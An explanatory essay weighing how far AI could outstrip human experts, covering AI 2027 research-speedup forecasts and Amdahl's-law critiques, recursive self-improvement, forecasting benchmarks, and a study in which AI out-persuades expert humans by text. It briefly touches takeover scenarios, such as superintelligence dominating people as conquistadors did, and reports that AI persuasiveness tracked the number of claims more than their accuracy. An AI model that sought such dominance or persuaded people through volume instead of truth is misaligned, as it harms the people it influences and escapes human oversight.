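AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how much such systems would speed up the research. Its first milestone is a "superhuman coder", which would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company could run 30 copies for each of its researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding overall would become about 100 times as fast. That speedup is in writing the code, whereas Anthropic's 52-fold result was for how fast the finished code ran.

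Kokotajlo and Lifland expect research as a whole to become only about 5 times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. If this other work stayed the same, Amdahl's law would allow a gain of 5 only when coding took up at least 81% of research time. They justify their estimate by arguing that fast coding would change how a company uses its computers.

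For example, a company might give its most important project a fifth of its computing power. Giving the project all of it might make the work only 1.5 times as fast, because the processors would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the project could go about 5 times as fast. The company's other projects would have to wait, so Kokotajlo and Lifland put the overall gain from shifting computing power this way at 1.5 to 3. They also estimate gains from running smaller experiments, catching bugs in advance and testing more things at once. Multiplying their estimates gives 5.8, which they lower to 5 and describe as a guess.

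Multiplying separate gains can easily overstate the total. When Kokotajlo and Lifland used this method for a system as good as the best human researchers at every part of AI research, they got a speedup of 417 times. They thought this was too high and settled on 25 times, based mainly on surveys.

One likely reason is that the gains overlap. Suppose bugs waste 40% of a company's experiments. Checking the code beforehand could prevent all of that waste and make research 1.67 times as fast. Stopping faulty experiments the moment they started would have almost the same effect. Multiplying the two gains gives 2.8, but doing both would still make research only about 1.67 times as fast, because they save the same time.

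A small survey shows the same problem. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered the thought experiment described earlier, with 30 fast copies of each employee. They estimated that AI progress would be 1.5 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. When they estimated the gains from separate causes, such as better debugging and smaller experiments, the product of those gains averaged 14. Both averages are far below the 900-fold increase in labour.

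### Is AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law?

The scenario's later stages require much larger speedups. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that they would be possible only if AI accelerated almost every detail of the work. The table shows the largest share of the work that could stay at human speed at each stage if everything else took no time. The last column converts this share into hours of a 2,000-hour working year.

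| AI system | Forecast speedup | Most work that could stay at human speed | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% | 400 |
| As good as the best AI researcher, but faster | 25 | 4% | 80 |
| Far better than the best AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% | 8 |
| Far better than people at every mental task | 2,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

The critic argues that improving AI involves much more than designing and running experiments. People also collect and clean data, design tests of what a model can do, check its safety and manage long training runs. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. Suppose there are 200 of them, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI gives little help with 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can become at most 100 times as fast.

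AI 2027's defenders reply, first, that better choices can compensate for slow steps, as in the example with 12 experiments. The critic accepts that they can, but doubts that they would make up for every slow step. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill, which AI systems will probably acquire later than coding.

Ryan Greenblatt gave a second, stronger reply, which is that AI 2027 defines each milestone by the system's weakest relevant skill. A "superhuman AI researcher" must be at least as good as the best people at whatever would otherwise hold up the work, so by definition no human bottleneck remains. It would also work much faster than people. If the system only matched a person's skill at the 10 difficult activities but did them 30 times as fast, the limit in the critic's example would rise from 100 to 3,000.

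*Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* concedes this point and withdraws the critic's claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone is reached. But a milestone that requires AI to be good at everything may take much longer to reach. The critic still doubts that AI will improve quickly at messy tasks whose results are hard to check. Until it does, people will do some of the work, and their share will limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

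Computing power could limit even a system that was better than people at everything. Researchers who worked 30 times as fast would have a thirtieth as much computing power for the same amount of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland used informal polls of researchers to estimate that AI progress would become about 7 times as fast rather than 30.

A better researcher could get more from each experiment. One commenter guessed that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power about 10 times as well as a typical one. An AI that exceeded the best employee by twice that gap would be 10 × 10, or 100, times better than that employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own survey suggests a smaller gap. They asked eight people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was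 6.25 times. Doubling that gap in the same way would give a factor of about 39, but nobody knows whether the pattern continues beyond the best people.

Another commenter asked the critic to imagine an AI company with the same computers as OpenAI, but with ordinary researchers who think and write code at a hundredth of the normal speed. It would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, so perhaps much faster and better researchers would make progress much faster. But a slowdown can have a larger effect than an equal speedup. Suppose research is half thinking and half waiting for computers. Thinking 100 times slower would make the work take about 50 times as long, while thinking 100 times faster would make it only 1.98 times as fast, because the waiting would remain. Researchers could reduce the waiting by choosing fewer or smaller experiments, so the real difference would probably be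 less extreme.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, predicts in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that AI will fully automate coding about 3 to 5 years later than the group's earlier model predicted. A significant part of the change comes from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research while people still do some of the coding.

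## How large could the ratio become?

Nobody has a reliable upper limit for the ratio between AI and human experts. The arguments for very large ratios are strongest for speed and for the number of copies of a system that a company can run, where factors of thousands or more seem possible. The arguments for modest ratios mostly concern the quality of a single answer, and they apply to some tasks much more than others. Researchers have recently tested two tasks on which people seemed to be near the limit of possible performance. The best AI systems now roughly match the best people in forecasting and are well ahead of them in persuasion by text.

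### Faster thinking and more copies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways to exceed human intelligence. A system could think as people do but much faster, consist of many minds that work together well, or think better than people do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate how much faster a machine could be than a neuron in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. They assume that a machine would need 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural signal. At a billion operations a second, the machine could produce a million signals a second, 10,000 times as many as the fastest neurons.

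This is an estimate of what physics allows, and today's language models don't work this way. It also leaves out the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires, though Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would need many more steps. Most importantly, the estimate covers only the time spent thinking. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, Amdahl's law limits the gain to a factor of 10, however fast the thinking is.

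Yudkowsky and Soares add that a small advantage may be enough, because fairly modest leads in science and planning have let some groups of people dominate others. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who also had help from smallpox and local allies.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher standard for superintelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is roughly as capable as a typical person at most mental tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must do better, on virtually every task, than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. It must also finish in about a tenth of the time or less. With 30,000 experts, that would mean doing 300,000 years of expert work in a year. This is a definition, so it doesn't show that anyone could build such a system.

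Genewein and colleagues take the possibility seriously because AI has several advantages that grow with computing power. A system can read and think faster, hold more in memory and move to better hardware, and its owner can copy it along with everything it has learned. They estimate that effective computing power has grown about tenfold a year, the product of a 1.5-fold improvement in computing per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in investment and a 3-fold gain from better algorithms. Another ten years at this rate would multiply it by 10 billion.

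Even if investment doesn't grow, they expect the cost of running a given AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, a cost ratio of about a million for work of the same quality.

Genewein and colleagues leave open whether more computing power also produces better work. If each equal step in ability required ten times as much computing power, a 10-billion-fold increase would produce only ten steps. The trends may also end sooner, since companies can't increase their spending on chips by a factor of 2.5 every year forever.

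Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* why Google DeepMind's safety planning assumes "no human ceiling". They see no fundamental obstacle that would stop current methods at the human level. They add that even human-level abilities, run at greater scale and speed, could produce results beyond what people accomplish. They also point to AlphaFold, a program that already predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can.

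This is a sensible assumption for safety planning, because preparing unnecessarily for powerful systems is better than being unprepared if they arrive. But it doesn't indicate how large the ratio could be, since a system only 1% better than the best expert at every task would already have passed the human ceiling.

### How far are people from the limit?

In his 2016 review, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala looks for an answer in research on human expertise, starting from the finding that experts need a predictable subject and good feedback. Weather forecasters see similar conditions repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists get much less useful feedback, and experience improves their judgement far less.

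People also have trouble keeping many causes in mind at once. According to research by the psychologist Gary Klein, people's mental simulations tend to involve only about three causes and six steps, whereas a computer model can have thousands of variables. Sotala therefore expects that an AI with a larger working memory could make better predictions, especially if it could investigate several possibilities at once and combine the results.

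His best evidence comes from superforecasters, the most accurate participants in a large forecasting contest. They predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. This shows that ordinary forecasters could improve a lot, but not how much superforecasters could.

A larger simulation also helps only if its inputs are accurate enough. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubled every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Sotala accepts that such limits exist, but sees no reason to think people are close to them in every field. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories and instruments.

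### Can AI keep improving itself?

The ratio could grow much larger if AI systems improved AI and the improved systems then did the same. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on k. Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10% to a system's original ability, and each later round adds k times as much as the round before.

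| k | Total gain after 20 rounds | Total gain with unlimited rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 200% | No limit |
| 1.1 | 573% | No limit |
| 1.5 | About 66,000% | No limit |

Yudkowsky gives an argument for each of three possibilities. The argument for a k below 1 is that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain, and that researchers make the easy discoveries first. The argument for a k just above 1 is that people have reinvested their discoveries for centuries, yet economic growth has stayed roughly exponential, and that a single AI would at first add little to the work of billions of people.

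Yudkowsky argues that k is well above 1. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one before it, so evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each gain in intelligence. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to make their own brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could improve its own hardware and software.

Each argument has a gap. The first relies on problems that have to be solved exactly, but practical work often allows shortcuts. The second is based on a history in which human brains stayed the same. The third extrapolates from evolution to engineering, but an AI company has to wait for training runs and new chips.

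Returns usually shrink within a single task. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 gained little after the first two hours when it took Anthropic's hiring test. But this is weak evidence about k, because the model wasn't improving itself as it worked.

### Arguments for modest ratios

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, suspects that intelligence has an optimum. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes him on the blog Noahpinion describing intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns information into results, and that efficiency cannot exceed 100 percent. Chollet compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller.

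Chollet accepts that individuals fall short of the optimum and that machines are faster and have better memories, but he thinks people can get most of those benefits from tools such as notes and computers. His argument implies a small ratio only if people are already close to the optimum, which he doesn't demonstrate. Even a small gap can matter, because a slightly higher success rate can mean far fewer failures.

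*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives a mathematical version of the upper bound. It defines intelligence as average performance across all the environments a computer could simulate, with simpler ones counting for more. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real systems can only approximate it. Games have a similar limit, since nobody can improve on perfect play in noughts and crosses. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take far too much computation.

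Even if scores have a maximum, we can't work out the largest possible ratio without knowing how people score. If people scored 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, no system could do more than twice as well, but if they scored 0.001, the ratio could approach 1,000. Hutter doubts that people are near the maximum, though he can't rule it out. He, Genewein and colleagues later concluded that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence.

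Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a narrower, more testable claim. In a passage from their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) quoted on Noahpinion, they argue that few real tasks are like chess, where human limitations allow AI to pull far ahead. In many other tasks, they argue, chance causes unavoidable errors, and trained people already do nearly as well as possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

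Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more gets done if only intelligence increases. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Slow experiments, missing data, laws and physical limits can hold back AI in the same way.

Amodei still expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a speed ratio of about 10. His approach is useful because it draws attention to what a task requires besides intelligence. But it could be consistent with almost any ratio, depending on how scarce those other requirements are and how well an intelligent system can work around them.

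### Forecasting and the limits of prediction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's ongoing forecasting test. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

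Some of the test's questions come from prediction sites and often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these. Other questions come from data such as share prices, where a computer can easily look up what usually happens. In a preliminary ranking on those questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of superforecasters.

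"Indistinguishable" here means that the data are consistent with equal accuracy but also with a modest difference (the p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41). The comparison is also weaker because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

Results from the forecasting site Metaculus have been less favourable to AI. A team of its professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in each of four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, though one of the leads was small enough to be due to chance. People and AI systems answered the same new questions in these contests, which makes the comparison fairer than ForecastBench's, but the AI systems used models that are now old. In May 2026, the professionals were still ahead of every individual AI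 system on the site's leaderboard.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate how far AI could surpass the best human forecasters. He uses a scale from Metaculus on which an average person scores about 0, the best AI system 30, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50.

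Alexander makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, about how good the best possible AI forecaster would be. Each assumes that the AI would beat the best people by as much as some earlier method beat its predecessor, or by as much as chess programs beat people. He then asks what chance the AI would give, on average, to an event that is going to happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%.

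| The AI's lead over the best people is like that of... | Score | Average forecast | Could come from forecasts of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple statistics | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% |
| Samotsvety over professional forecasters | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% |
| Chess programs over the best players | 85 | 62% | 75% or 25% |

The last column, which isn't Alexander's, shows why an average of 54% is more useful than it looks. Suppose the market assigns a probability of 50% to every event, while the AI assigns 64% to half of them and 36% to the rest. If the AI is well calibrated, 64% of the events in the first group happen and 36% of those in the second. The AI will therefore have assigned 64% to 64% of the events that happen and 36% to the others, which averages 54%.

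Someone who paid 50 cents for a bet worth 64 cents would make an average profit of 28%, as long as buying it didn't move the price. A forecast only 1.08 times as high as the market's (54 divided by 50) could make a trader rich.

The first anchor comes from a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-authored. Prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models for sport, and 6% less for film revenues. Reeves takes this to suggest that forecasters may be near the limit. Alexander replies that sport is an unusually hard case, because leagues use salary caps and other rules to keep teams evenly matched. Forecasters on Metaculus beat a guess of 50% by about three times as much as the sports markets did. But the study had considered whether evenly matched teams explained its result, and found that the markets' lead was still small in games between strong and weak teams.

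The second anchor depends heavily on Samotsvety's score. Alexander uses 50, which comes from the team's own account of its record, but one reviewer suggested that 40 was more realistic. A score of 40 would cut Samotsvety's lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5, and the best possible score from 65 to 45. The third anchor uses the same gap, so it would fall from 85 to about 55. Alexander admits that he estimated many of these numbers roughly, with help from AI.

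### The chess comparison

Chess ratings show who is likely to win but not how far either player is from perfect play. Handicaps give a better idea of that distance. When programs first overtook the best players in the late 1990s, a one-pawn handicap was enough to erase their advantage. According to Alexander, programs can now overcome a handicap equivalent to about 2.4 pawns, so human players must have been at least that far from perfect play.

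He rounds this up to 3 pawns, or about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then assumes the same ratio for forecasting, so that the gap between the best forecasters and perfect forecasting is about three times Samotsvety's lead over professional forecasters.

Nobody knows whether the handicap will stop growing at 3 pawns. Alexander got an estimated limit of 3 to 5 pawns from an AI model, but he couldn't follow its explanation. The same program could also give a beginner a much larger handicap, because beginners make more mistakes. And there is no particular reason to expect the gap between two groups of forecasters to match the gap between two groups of chess players.

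A bigger problem is that chess players can see the whole board, while election forecasters lack much of the information that will decide the result, and some of the events that will affect it haven't happened yet. Chess may show how far human reasoning is from perfect, but it doesn't show how much perfect reasoning would help when information is incomplete.

Some of Alexander's readers objected that programs can practise chess by playing millions of games against themselves, which isn't possible in forecasting. He answers that this affects how hard it is to build a better forecaster, not how much better one could be. He thinks it about 70% likely that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. The results are also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because AI has so far at most matched those forecasters.

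### Persuading people by text

AI has a much clearer lead in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, an AI or a person tried to change a participant's view on a British political issue. Participants didn't know which they were talking to, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

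The human persuaders included about the top 10% of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Human effect | AI effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 12.9 points | 2.7 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 points | 12.8 points | 1.8 |
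| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 12.8 points | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 12.9 points | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 13.8 points | 1.4 |
| Professional canvassers raising donations | 6.6 pence | 21.3 pence | 3.2 |

Each effect is the change minus the control group's change. The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual persuader in the first two experiments clearly did better than the AI.

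The largest ratio comes from the fourth experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI was more than three times as effective as they were, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI's lead stayed at 14.7 pence, the ratio would be between about 2.3 and 11.

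The ratio also compares only the extra money raised. If people would have given 40 pence anyway, for example, the total would have been about 61 pence with the AI and 47 pence with the canvassers, and the ratio of the totals would have been 1.3.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did.

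The AI therefore wrote more than 500 times as fast as the debaters but changed participants' views only 1.6 times as much. One likely reason is that participants still had to read its replies. The rules may have increased the AI's lead, since the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the participant had answered. Canvassers who normally work face to face might do better in person.

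Most of the effect on political views was gone when the researchers asked again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

These results are strong evidence that trained people are not near the limit of persuasion by text. They don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. Giving part of a £1 bonus to a well-known charity is only slightly against a person's interests, so it tests that prediction weakly.

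### Limits on quality, speed and copies

In these conversations, writing faster made the AI more persuasive. On many other tasks, working faster or running more copies would let an AI produce more work without making each result better.

A company that runs 1,000 copies of an AI forecaster can answer 1,000 times as many questions as it could with one copy. Averaging their forecasts on a single question brings a much smaller gain, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If shared mistakes account for half of each copy's average squared error, averaging can reduce the typical error by a factor of at most about 1.4, however many copies the company runs.

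Speed has a similar limit. Hutter points out that if a system speeds up and its surroundings don't, it has more time to think about each new piece of information. This should improve its decisions, but there may be only so much that anyone can learn from the same facts. To learn more, the system has to wait for new ones. Genewein and colleagues note that experiments have to run in real time when they involve living things, economies or other systems that computers can't simulate accurately.

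Smith argues on Noahpinion that AI could greatly increase productivity even if it never became much wiser than the most thoughtful people. Companies can build more data centres and robots faster than a country can raise more workers. AI could also collect practical knowledge that no single person has. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. Smith says nobody can write down exactly how Zeiss does this, because the method consists of many small habits spread among its employees. With enough cameras and sensors in a factory, an AI might find such tricks and suggest improvements by processing a lot of data quickly.

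Smith also suggests that AI could learn patterns too complicated for a person to grasp, which would raise the limit on quality as well. Language models learned to write fluently although linguists never found a simple set of rules that explains how people do it. If economies or turbulent air follow such patterns, an AI might make predictions that no group of experts could match. This would weaken Chollet's argument that people can make up the difference with tools, but nobody knows how many such patterns there are.

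An AI forecaster might therefore be only slightly better than experts on any one question and still answer thousands of questions they would never have time to consider. The value of those extra answers depends on how many of the questions matter and whether anyone can act on the answers in time.
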